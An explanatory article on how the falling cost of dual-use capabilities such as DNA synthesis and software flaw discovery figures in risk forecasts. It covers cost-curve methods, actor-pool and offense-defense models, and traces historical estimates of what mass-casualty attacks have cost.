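# The falling cost of dual-use capabilities and its use in risk forecasts

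## What a cost curve measures

A dual-use capability is an ability with ordinary beneficial uses that people can also use to cause harm, military or otherwise. The term is broader than "dual-use items" in the European Union's 2021 export rules, which EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, summarizes as items with both civil and military purposes, including software and technology. Several dual-use capabilities have become far cheaper, and writers on catastrophic risk cite the falling prices as a warning sign. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, lists the falling cost of DNA synthesis among the trends that could put custom biological agents within reach of people without institutional backing.

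Price records exist for at least four such capabilities. DNA synthesis means making DNA strands to a customer's chosen sequence, mostly for research and drug development. Its curve gives the price per base, which is one letter of the genetic code. Commercial satellite imagery is pictures of the ground that companies take from orbit and sell to farmers, insurers, newsrooms and governments. Its curve usually gives the price per square kilometre at a stated resolution, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers.

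Drones are aircraft with no pilot on board, ranging from hobbyists' camera quadcopters to large military machines. The unit is one aircraft of a given type. Discovering software flaws means searching for programming mistakes that let an outsider make a program do something its maker never intended. Defenders look for these mistakes to fix them, and attackers look for them to break in. The unit is one flaw in a specific product, or one exploit (working code that uses a flaw to gain some effect) for that product.

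A cost curve is a series of dated costs or prices for a fixed unit, usually plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each gridline marks a tenfold change and a steady percentage decline makes a straight line. (Economics textbooks use the same name for a graph of cost against the quantity a firm produces.) The best-known example in biology began in 2000, when Robert Carlson, then a research fellow in Berkeley, wanted numbers on which to base a long-range forecast. Others named the results Carlson Curves. Carlson (2022) writes that it took him years to get comfortable with the name because the curve "is just data rather than a law of the universe".

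### From the price of an input to the price of harm

Carlson's curve tracks an input price, which is what a buyer pays for one ingredient of a larger project. This price can differ for years from the production cost, which is what the maker spends to supply that ingredient. According to Carlson, firms that make DNA have frequently charged less per base than they spent. Some went bankrupt as a result, and others accept the loss because it brings in other business. Part of a fall in price may therefore come from investors covering losses rather than from better chemistry, and the price can rise again once the surviving firms face less competition.

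A price can also understate progress in the factory. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* examines the wartime records of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle. Direct labour per airframe fell 89%, from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The price the government paid fell only about 40%, from $242,200 for the first mass-produced B-17 to $144,824 for the last. Materials dominated the cost of a complete aircraft, so the price did not have to fall as fast as the labour hours.

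Neither number measures the cost of an attempt, which is everything that one try at an act requires, including labour, skill, time, failures along the way and the risk of being caught. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) count time, effort, knowledge and scalability among the costs of each phase of a cyberattack, and acknowledge that putting numbers on these is subjective. Much of the cost has no market price, such as a year spent learning a technique or the risk of a prison sentence.

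The price of harm is the expected cost of causing one unit of harm, such as one casualty or one dollar of loss:

price of harm = cost of an attempt ÷ (probability of success × harm if successful)

The identity follows from a standard way of estimating risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines the expected annual harm from one kind of attack as the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. If every attempt costs the same, total spending is the number of attempts times that cost. The number of attempts therefore cancels when spending is divided by harm to give the price of harm. This makes the price of harm easy to work with, but it also means that the price alone is not a forecast, because even a very low price leads to no harm if nobody tries. The formula also treats failed attempts as harmless,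 which will sometimes be wrong.

If an attempt costs $100,000, succeeds one time in ten and causes ten units of harm when it succeeds, it causes one unit on average, so the cost per unit of harm is $100,000. If an ingredient that accounts for $2,000 of that budget becomes 100 times cheaper, it costs $20, and the cost per unit of harm falls to $98,020. Even if the ingredient were free, the saving would be only 2%. On a logarithmic chart with a gridline at each factor of ten, the ingredient's cost drops two gridlines, while the cost per unit of harm moves by less than the thickness of the line.

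If the ingredient returns to its old price but the probability of success doubles to one in five, $100,000 produces two units of harm on average. The average cost per unit of harm therefore halves to $50,000.

This is why work on AI misuse focuses so much on success rates. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures one form of it as the probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the probability without AI. If the cost of an attempt and the harm per success stay the same, an uplift of 2 halves the attacker's expected cost of causing a given amount of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) likewise puts more effort into estimating the likelihood of each step than the cost.

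The 2% example assumes that the attacker changes nothing else. If a cheaper input lets an attacker afford a hundred practice runs instead of one, the attacker may get better at the task and become more likely to succeed. A fall in an input's price can therefore matter more than the input's share of the budget suggests, but the input's cost curve doesn't show how much more.

Harm per success can change the result more than either cost or skill. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Attacking the more popular program therefore costs more in total but less per affected user.

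Whether an attack pays also depends on the defender's spending. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses a simple model in which the attacker's expected payoff is the probability of success times the value of the target, minus the cost of the attack. The probability rises with the attacker's spending and falls with the defender's. If the attacker gains whatever the victim loses, an attack pays when it costs less than one dollar per dollar of expected loss. A tool that gets cheaper for both sides might leave that ratio unchanged. The break-even point also constrains only attackers who want money, since someone who wants casualties doesn't need to make a profit.

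### The binding constraint

Most attempts require several phases to succeed. Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of these phases, each conditional on the earlier ones having worked. If three phases have probabilities of 90%, 90% and 10%, the attempt succeeds about 8% of the time. Making both easy phases certain raises that to 10%, while raising only the hard phase from 10% to 20% doubles it to about 16%.

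If the hard phase has no chance of success, neither does the chain, however cheap the other phases become. The hard phase is then the binding constraint, the requirement that stops an actor no matter how much the others are eased. Rodriguez and colleagues look for a milder version, which they call a bottleneck, meaning a stage of an attack with significant hurdles for the attacker. They identify bottlenecks from records of real breaches and from experts' estimates of relative cost, and they propose testing AI systems on those stages. A high score on a stage that was never difficult would be weak evidence about risk.

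A requirement is a constraint only if there is no way around it. When either of two routes is enough, Anterola and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success as one minus the chance that both fail, so routes with a 10% and a 30% chance give 37% together. Closing the 10% route only lowers the overall chance to 30%.

The constraint can also be non-technical. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that knowledge of how to build a weapon has rarely been the only limiting factor, and that terrorist groups with close ties to a local population have reason to avoid indiscriminate mass killing because they depend on that population for recruits and resources. A cheaper ingredient makes no difference to such a group unless its aims change. The same fall in cost can be important to a group that wants to kill indiscriminately but lacks the skill.

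### Halving time and the problem of units

The usual summary of a cost curve is its halving time, the time a cost takes to fall by half at a constant rate of decline. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write a constant decline as

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

where p(0) is the starting cost, t is time in years and μ is the annual rate of change, negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Setting p(t) to half of p(0) gives

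halving time = ln 2 ÷ |μ| ≈ 0.69 ÷ |μ|

With only two observations, the halving time is the number of years between them, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old cost to the new one. A price that goes from $80 to $10 in nine years has halved three times, once every three years. Farmer and Lafond's estimated rates correspond to halving times of about 17 months for transistors, seven years for solar modules and 35 years for milk in the United States.

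A halving time applies to a particular product over a particular period, but people tend to quote it without specifying either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a halving time of 15 months for DNA synthesis costs, citing a 2009 source. Carlson's own table for 2009 to 2017 implies about 22 months for whole genes and about 12 years for short strands made by the older column method.

The unit a cost curve tracks can also change over time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of the transistor, which performs quite differently inside a modern chip than it did as a separate part. A quality-adjusted price corrects for this. Statisticians estimate how much each feature adds to a product's price, then calculate what the old product would have cost with the new one's features. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics'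 *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI*, a $250 television with a 27-inch tube is replaced by a $1,250 model with a 42-inch plasma screen. The sticker price rises 400%, but the old set would have cost an estimated $1,345 with the new set's features, so the quality-adjusted price falls 7.1%.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on standard AI tests has fallen by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. But running a leading model through a demanding test can still cost thousands of dollars, because buyers keep moving up to more capable models.

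A further problem with adjusting for quality is that people who use a dual-use capability for different purposes may value different features. The Bureau of Labor Statistics values features by what consumers pay for them. A better camera makes a drone worth more to a wedding photographer but may make no difference to someone who wants to cause harm with it. A cost curve that is perfectly adjusted for consumers could therefore still be wrong for a study of harm.

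### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two rules of thumb describe how costs fall. The more famous one, Moore's law, began as a claim about chips. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest had been doubling roughly every year. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years, which is a halving time of about 18 months. Researchers have since extended the name to any technology. Nagy and colleagues use it to mean that cost falls at a constant rate over time, so the halving time stays the same however much people make or buy.

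Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of aeroplanes against their place in the production sequence and found a straight line when both axes were logarithmic. As a formula,

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit and b sets the speed of the decline. Each doubling of everything ever made cuts the cost by the same percentage, which people call the learning rate. For solar panels it is about 20%, as Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports. For labour hours on the B-17, Mishina gets 27.9% from the usual simple regression, though he warns that the regression gives a biased estimate.

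The two rules coincide whenever cumulative output grows at a constant rate, because every doubling then takes the same number of years. At a learning rate of 20%, cost halves after about 3.1 doublings. If cumulative output doubles every two years, cost halves in a little over six years, and a chart of cost against time looks like Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues found that output grew roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies they examined, and that the two rules forecast costs about equally well.

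Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when demand changes. If output in that example doubled every four years instead of every two, the halving time of cost would also double under Wright's law, to more than twelve years, but would stay the same under Moore's law. The difference matters for dual-use goods because their buyers are overwhelmingly civilian. If Wright's law describes a real cause, purchases by civilian buyers such as photographers and drug companies are driving down the cost of these goods, and a slump or a restriction in the civilian market would slow the decline for everyone else too.

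It is hard to tell from the curves whether production experience causes costs to fall. A steady fall with each doubling of cumulative output is weak evidence that it does, as Clancy explains in his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, because progress from entirely different sources would produce much the same curve. Better evidence comes from the Second World War, when military need, rather than low prices, set demand. Our World in Data describes a study by François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer which found that weapons prices fell as wartime production surged, and that the decline slowed again after the war. Increasing output therefore does seem to lower costs, at least for mass-produced hardware.

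Many things follow neither rule. Farmer and Lafond note that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend, and that electricity from nuclear plants generally became two or three times more expensive over the decades they chart.

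## Why cheaper means might raise the risk of mass harm

The fear that technology will put mass killing within reach of small groups is older than Carlson's curve. In 1997 the economist Martin Shubik framed it in terms of how many people a small group of a given size can kill. A dozen attackers with knives can kill a limited number of people before somebody stops them, and better weapons raise that number. Later writers mostly fix the level of harm instead, at something close to the end of civilization, and ask how many people could cause it.

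Yudkowsky (2006), an early writer on the dangers of AI, joked about this in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Under his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every eighteen months. The numbers are a parody of Moore's law and aren't based on data. The chapter was about AI, and before the joke Yudkowsky complained that more computing power makes AI easier to build but no easier to build safely. He thought few people would destroy the world on purpose, so his law is about careless people at least as much as murderous ones.

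### "Easy nukes"

The best-known version of the argument is a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019). Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that physics had instead let anyone set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method, and a ban on the materials would fail because glass and metal are everywhere. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed by nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

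Bostrom's general hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

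The more harm a weapon can do in a single use, the more it can cost to make and still threaten civilization. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. If the same team could spend that year making a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

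### Sotos's lifetime formula

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used a mathematical model of a similar idea to try to estimate how long civilizations that can communicate between stars tend to last. His model has two parameters. E is the number of actors who hold some means of ending civilization, and P is the probability that a given actor uses it in a given year, on purpose or by accident.

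Each actor gets through a year without ending civilization with probability 1 − P. If the actors are independent, and E and P stay constant, the probability that civilization survives for y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The mean lifetime is the area under this curve, −1 ÷ (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is very close to −P, and so

mean lifetime ≈ 1 ÷ (E × P)

The derivation is sound, and the exact value is always slightly below the approximation. The median lifetime is shorter than the mean, about 0.7 ÷ (E × P), because a few civilizations last much longer than the rest and raise the mean. With a million actors who each have a one-in-a-billion chance of acting per year, the mean lifetime is 1,000 years and the median is about 700.

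Sotos puts E at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how high biotechnology might raise it, he counted the people who had published papers that the medical database PubMed indexed under "genetic techniques" between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. If a few innovations raised E to 10,000, and P were one in ten million, civilization would have a 1% chance of ending within about ten years.

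These counts are a weak guide to E. Sotos defines E to include only actors who have everything they need, including a way to deliver the weapon at scale, and he concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms than publish on genetics. P has even less support, because Sotos assumes values for it instead of estimating them from any record of behaviour.

He also writes that his lifetimes are a best case, because any spread of P around its average would shorten them. He is right if the spread is between actors. If one actor in a million is certain to act this year and the others never would, their average P is one in a million. The formula then gives civilization a 37% chance of surviving the year, when the true chance is zero.

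But the spread can also come from ignorance about a value of P that all the actors share, which has the opposite effect. Suppose the total annual risk, E × P, is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The average is about 0.5%, and at that rate civilization would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Averaging the chance of survival over the two possibilities instead gives about 45%, nearly all of it from the case where the risk is low. Putting a single best guess for P into the formula therefore underestimates the chance of long-run survival, even if the guess is right on average.

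### The actor-pool model

All of these arguments depend on how many people could act and how many of those would. Written out with the cost of an attempt included, they share this form:

expected successful attacks per year = actors able to pay × share willing × attempts per willing actor per year × probability of success

The risk of mass harm depends on whether anyone tries to cause it, as well as on the price of an attempt. Suppose a million actors could pay for an attempt, one in 100,000 of them is willing, each willing actor tries once a decade, and one attempt in ten works. There would then be one successful attack every ten years on average.

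The effect of a fall in cost depends on how budgets are distributed. A convenient assumption is a power law, under which the number of actors with budgets above c is proportional to c^(−α). Halving the cost then multiplies the number of actors who can afford the capability by 2^α. A price cut brings in relatively few newcomers when α is low, because budgets are very spread out, and more when α is high, because many actors have budgets just below the current price.

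| α | Pool after cost halves | After cost falls to a tenth | After cost falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 3.2 | × 10 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 10 | × 100 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 100 | × 10,000 |

If the other terms stay the same, halving the cost shortens the average gap between successful attacks in the example from ten years to about seven, five or two and a half, depending on α. The result is therefore very sensitive to α, which is hard to estimate because it depends on the budgets of people and groups who might attack, and they don't disclose them. The power law must also stop holding at some point, because once nearly everyone can afford an attempt, further price cuts add almost no one.

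Actors who could already pay might also try more often. If everyone spent their whole budget on attempts, halving the price would double the number each existing actor makes. With α = 2, total attempts would rise fourfold, the same as the number of actors, because most newcomers can afford only one attempt and the average per actor stays at about two. With α = 0.5, a few very rich actors make most of the attempts, so the total roughly doubles even though the number of actors grows by only 41%.

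The cost in this model is the cost of a whole attempt, but it is easy to use the price of a single input by mistake. In the earlier example, an ingredient became 100 times cheaper but the attempt became only 2% cheaper, so the pool would grow by 1% at α = 0.5 and by 4% at α = 2. If someone used the ingredient's price instead, the model would give a pool 10 times larger at α = 0.5 and 10,000 times larger at α = 2.

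Falling costs also imply that the pool keeps growing, but Sotos's basic formula holds its size, E, constant. For steady growth at rate r, he corrects a median lifetime of M years to ln(1 + r × M) ÷ r. If E grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years shrinks to about 195. If the cost of an attempt halves every five years and α is 1, the pool doubles every five years and the median shrinks from 600 years to 32. Sotos warns that exponential growth soon gives nonsensical results, so the correction is only good for short periods.

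### When skill is the binding constraint

Suppose 500 people in the world have the skill for some attack, and all of them could already pay for it. Halving the cost then multiplies the pool by exactly one, whether α is 0.5, 1 or 2. The pool grows only if the attack gets easier. (If some of the skilled people were short of money, a price cut would bring those people in, but the number with the skill would still cap the pool.)

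How fast the pool of capable people grows as an attack gets easier depends on how skill is distributed. Yudkowsky's joke can illustrate this, because IQ tests are scaled so that scores form a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the required IQ fell by one point every eighteen months, it would take 22.5 years to fall from 160 to 145, and 43 times as many people would then meet it. A later fall from 130 to 115 would take just as long and add far more people, but it would multiply the number by only seven. With a bell curve, the proportional increase is therefore largest while the skill is still very rare. IQ is a poor measure of laboratory skill or of the patience to finish a long project, so the example illustrates the general pattern but can't supply real figures.

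A price series might be informative about an attack that many people know how to carry out but few can afford. If few people know how to carry out the attack, a useful series would instead track how much training it takes, but hardly anyone publishes one.

### How many people are willing?

One objection is that hardly anyone wants to kill millions of people. Bostrom answers that for any randomly chosen person there is a small but appreciable chance that hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity would lead them to do it, so a large enough pool will contain some who would. He says that this "almost follows from the law of large numbers". The law makes the number of willing people predictable once the pool is large and the share is known, but the share has to be estimated from other evidence. Among 180,000 experts, a share of one in a million gives an expected 0.18 willing people, and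 a share of one in a billion gives 0.00018. For "easy nukes", where billions of people would have the means, even the lower share would produce a few attackers. For a capability that still needs years of training, the objection may well be right.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of engineered pandemics, argues that the historical record is a poor guide to future attacks because the people who might carry them out are not the people who attacked in the past. He notes that the September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people, and that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five. Natural pandemics and even dam failures have killed far more. But terrorists have mostly used violence as a political tool. Someone who sincerely believed that the world would be better without humans would have no use for an attack that killed five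 people or 5,000, because it would cause suffering without achieving the aim. Such a person would therefore not appear in the record until extinction looked achievable.

If Kaufman is right, the share of people willing to carry out an attack depends on how much harm it could do, so it cannot be estimated simply from past attacks. Greater potential harm would make some actors more willing and others less so, such as terrorist groups that avoid indiscriminate killing because they need local support. His argument makes the record of past attacks somewhat less reassuring, but it does not show that many people are willing to cause mass harm. The record would look the same if such people were fairly common but lacked the means, or if there were almost none of them.

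Another objection is that willingness and ability may be negatively correlated. People who finish a doctorate and keep a laboratory job may be less likely than average to want mass death, and people with violent delusions may be bad at long technical projects. Multiplying the number of able people by the share of the whole population that is willing would then overstate how many people are both. Kaufman suspects the correlation is sometimes positive, because he thinks the belief that humans should disappear is more common among serious, engineering-minded people, but he offers no data for this. Sotos mentions that somebody might also acquire the skill in order to use it, which could make the correlation positive.

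Even if ability and willingness to cause mass harm are negatively correlated today, the correlation offers less protection as the means get easier to use. Suppose 10,000 experts could carry out an attack and one in a million of them is willing, so the expected number of willing experts is 0.01. The technique then becomes easy enough for another 10,000 people who have not gone through the same training and selection. If one in 100,000 of these newcomers is willing, they add 0.1. The number of capable people has doubled, but the expected number who are also willing has risen elevenfold. A negative correlation therefore lowers the risk now but may make it rise faster later, and a model that multiplies average ability by average willingness misses both effects.

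### When defence gets cheaper too

The actor-pool model includes defense only implicitly, in the probability of success. But the technologies that help attackers often help defenders too. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarizes a historical argument of this kind by Maxwell Tabarrok. Offensive and defensive capabilities in computing and biology have both grown enormously over the past century, but he sees no large shift in the balance between them and no rise in attacks relative to how much people use the technology.

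A chart of deaths in conflict over the centuries, used as evidence in this debate, shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the offense-defense balance. That seems right, since deaths also depend on how often people choose to fight, and a weapon that nobody dares to use keeps deaths low even if it strongly favours the attacker. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* goes further and argues that technologies have no built-in balance, because so much depends on strategy and politics, although it treats biotechnology and AI as partial exceptions.

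In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask whether attackers or defenders gain when both invest more. A fall in cost that reaches both sides works like an increase in investment, because each can do more with the same budget.

Their clearest case is the search for software flaws. A program contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker therefore keeps only the flaws that the defender missed, known as zero-days because the maker has had no time to fix them. If the two sides search independently, each flaw that the attacker finds has a D ÷ N chance of being one that the defender has found too, which gives

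expected zero-days = A × (1 − D ÷ N)

as long as neither side has found everything. Take a program with ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker expects to end up with 0.9 zero-days. At five each the number peaks at 2.5, at eight each it is back down to 1.6, and at ten each it is zero.

Suppose a new tool halves the cost of finding a flaw for both sides. If each side was finding two flaws, each now finds four, and the attacker's expected zero-days rise from 1.6 to 2.4. If each was finding five, each now finds all ten, and the attacker's expected zero-days fall from 2.5 to zero. The same fall in cost can help either side, depending on how thorough the search already was. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive, because rising investment by both sides first helps the attacker exploit gaps the defender has left, then helps the defender cover everything.

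They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with few troops leaves weak points along the border and one with enough troops does not. They also list four conditions that are together sufficient for this pattern: full coverage of a point stops attacks there, the defender has the resources to cover every point fully, lower spending leaves some gaps, and the attacker's overall success depends on getting through somewhere.

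Missile defence probably does not meet the full-coverage condition. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model, each interceptor has a fixed chance of missing, so doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the expected number of hits. They doubt that a ship could ever put enough interceptors in the air to block every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Swarms of defensive drones might manage it, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "plausible but far from certain".

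The software model optimistically assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it. It may be too pessimistic in another respect, because if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so they have no result for the case that most worries Bostrom, Sotos and Kaufman. Sotos gives reasons to doubt that defenders could ever cover every point of attack in that case. Each possible agent might need its own countermeasure, and defenders would have to detect the outbreak, identify the agent, and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the disease took hold. If he is right, cheaper biology could keep favouring attackers for a long time.

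However, some defences don't depend on knowing the agent. Kaufman's own remedies include much better and cheaper protective equipment, which would let essential workers keep society running during a pandemic. A good enough mask doesn't have to be designed for a particular virus, so in Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms it covers many points of attack at once. In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability ends when stopping the technology from doing unacceptable damage becomes reasonably affordable, and how soon that happens depends on the cost curve of the defence.

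## What attacks have cost: estimates and records

The best-known estimates of the cost of mass harm compare four types of weapon. In a large attack on civilians, casualties supposedly cost about $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve gas and $1 with biological weapons. Writers usually credit these figures to a 1969 United Nations panel. One popular version gives only a ratio, with a biological weapon costing 0.05% as much as a conventional one for similar casualties per square kilometre.

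These figures are spending divided by damage, so they come closer to a price of harm than the price of a base of DNA does. But the same unit of damage can represent very different amounts of harm. A square kilometre can contain 20,000 people or none, and "casualties" can mean anything from a week of fever to death.

### Tracing the numbers

A panel of fourteen experts, each from a different country, did write the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969) for the Secretary-General, U Thant. But the four numbers are not in its chapter on economics, its table comparing classes of weapon or its conclusions, the obvious places for a cost estimate. The table has no column for conventional weapons, so the $2,000 figure cannot have come from it.

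The numbers were circulating by 1987, eighteen years after the panel met. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Terrorism*, a review of the literature, quotes two of them from a book published that year, *America the Vulnerable* by Joseph Douglass and Neil Livingstone, which cites a "1969 estimate" of $600 for nerve gas and $1 for biological weapons. The review also notes that the book appears to contradict itself, because a few pages earlier Douglass and Livingstone call chemical agents cheaper than biological ones. It is unclear where they got the estimate. The UN experts thanked five organizations for written submissions, including the World Health Organization and a Stockholm peace research institute, and one of those submissions may have contained it. If so, the figure came from an outside contributor and now carries the panel's authority, even though the panel left it out of its own comparison.

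Douglass and Livingstone argued that the danger was urgent. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Book warns of a new arms race*, they called chemical and biological weapons "the poor man's atomic bomb" and forecast that by the end of the century at least 50 countries would have such weapons or the capacity to make them. The part about capacity was almost certain to come true, since the UN experts had already written in 1969 that any industrially advanced country could acquire whatever biological capability it wanted.

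The numbers then appeared in official writing. Danzig (1996), in *Biological Warfare*, gave all four, crediting them to "a United Nations expert". Richard Danzig was Under Secretary of the US Navy at the time and wanted more spending on defences. He conceded that the figures were outdated but wrote, without a calculation to support this, that the relative orders of magnitude were "still quite valid". His caveat makes the numbers harder to dismiss, because inflation cancels out in a ratio, which therefore doesn't look as dated as a price in 1969 dollars.

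Another page of the Jewish Virtual Library cites fifteen works, published between 1976 and 1992, in support of the view that chemical and biological weapons are less expensive, easier to obtain and harder to detect. A reader would have to search all fifteen to learn how many contain an original cost estimate.

### What the 1969 panel did estimate

The experts' own comparison was of attacks by a single bomber on a completely unprotected population. They estimated that a one-megaton nuclear weapon would affect up to 300 square kilometres, a load of nerve agent up to 60, and a load of biological agent up to 100,000. They also estimated that building a substantial independent capability over several years would cost a country $5 billion to $10 billion for nuclear weapons, and $1 billion to $5 billion each for chemical and biological weapons.

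These areas might explain the famous cost ratios. The biological area is about 330 times the nuclear one and about 1,700 times the chemical one, so anyone who assumed the three loads cost roughly the same would find biological weapons hundreds of times cheaper per square kilometre. This is a guess about the origin of the $1 figure, but a similar number could easily arise from the areas alone.

The investment figures start at $1 billion. A country that spent that much on biological weapons would have to cover a billion square kilometres, about twice the surface of the Earth, before its average cost fell to $1 per square kilometre. The $1 figure can therefore at most describe the extra cost of one more load for a country that has already paid for the research, factories and aircraft. The United Nations experts noted that a squadron of modern bombers costs far more than the bombs it carries.

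The areas are also uncertain. In a worked example elsewhere in the report, half of the unprotected people would become infected across about 5,000 square kilometres, a twentieth of the area in the table. Using the smaller area would make the cost per square kilometre 20 times higher for the same budget. The experts warned that their comparison ignored environmental factors and that such exercises were hypothetical at best, but they then introduced the table with "The figures speak for themselves." In a later chapter they called comparing the effectiveness of weapon classes "a hazardous and often futile exercise", because an army needs a weapon to achieve a particular objective, and neither area nor casualties measures that.

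They also concluded that chemical and biological weapons "are not a cheap substitute for other kinds of weapon". The New Zealand Press Association's *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind*, which a newspaper printed on 4 July 1969, reported both that conclusion and the investment ranges. But the foreword gives the opposite impression, because in it U Thant repeated his earlier remark that small laboratories could make such weapons "quite cheaply, quickly and secretly".

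The experts reasoned that no country could rely on chemical or biological weapons alone, so it would have to pay for them on top of its conventional forces. That reasoning does not apply to a small group with no army to maintain. The experts also accepted that individual weapons could cost much less than the full programme, and that any developing country could acquire a limited capability in one way or another. Their report contradicts the $1 figure but does not show that a crude attack would be expensive.

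### What plots have cost

Investigators have since collected records of what attackers spent. *The Financing of Jihadi Terrorist Cells in Europe* (2015), by Emilie Oftedal of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, examined 40 jihadist cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. She estimated that about three-quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. Most cells raised at least part of the money themselves, often from wages, savings, loans or petty crime, and only about a quarter received any from an international terrorist organization.

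Official estimates for some of the deadliest attacks are not much higher. The British government's account of the London bombings of 7 July 2005, in which the four bombers killed 52 people, put the cost at less than £8,000, including overseas travel. A UN team that monitors sanctions on al-Qaeda estimated in 2004 that the Bali bombings of 2002, which killed 202 people, cost about $50,000 and the Madrid train bombings, which killed more than 190, cost about $10,000. The September 11 attacks were an exception, and the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, concluded that the plotters spent between $400,000 and $500,000.

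Dividing that sum by the roughly 3,000 people who died gives about $130 to $170 per death. The result depends heavily on what counts as part of the attempt. The Commission also reported a CIA estimate that al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year before the attacks on all its activities, including training camps. Adding one year of that budget raises the figure to about $10,000 per death. Neither calculation is obviously right, because the plotters needed the organization but al-Qaeda did not build all of it for one attack.

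A second problem with these figures is that a list of the deadliest attacks includes only attempts that worked, so estimating the cost of harm from it assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only one in five comparable plots succeeded, the true cost would be five times higher. Oftedal's sample is better because it includes plots that the police stopped. But it understates what some of those plots would have cost, since a cell that the police arrest early never spends the rest of its budget.

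### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than any cell in Oftedal's sample, with estimates of its assets as high as $1 billion. It also had trained scientists, its own land and buildings, and a leader who wanted mass death. Danzig, who had repeated the $1 figure in 1996, later led the most detailed study of what the cult got for its money, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). He and his colleagues interviewed former members for the study, including some on death row.

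The Aum Shinrikyo cult's biological programme failed completely, killing nobody in repeated attempts at an attack over several years. Its chemical attack in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people, and in March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) gives the toll in Tokyo as eleven dead and more than 5,000 injured, of whom about 700 needed hospital treatment. Later counts put the deaths at 13 or 14. By contrast, the per-square-kilometre cost estimates implied that biological weapons would be 600 times more cost-effective than chemical ones.

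Even the chemical programme achieved far less than the cult intended. Aum spent millions of dollars on a factory to make sarin in bulk, but it never worked as planned, and the cult shut it down when it feared a police raid. Members hurriedly prepared the sarin for the Tokyo attack. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* attributes the low toll to the sarin's poor quality and a crude method of release, and suggests that casualties could otherwise have reached the tens of thousands.

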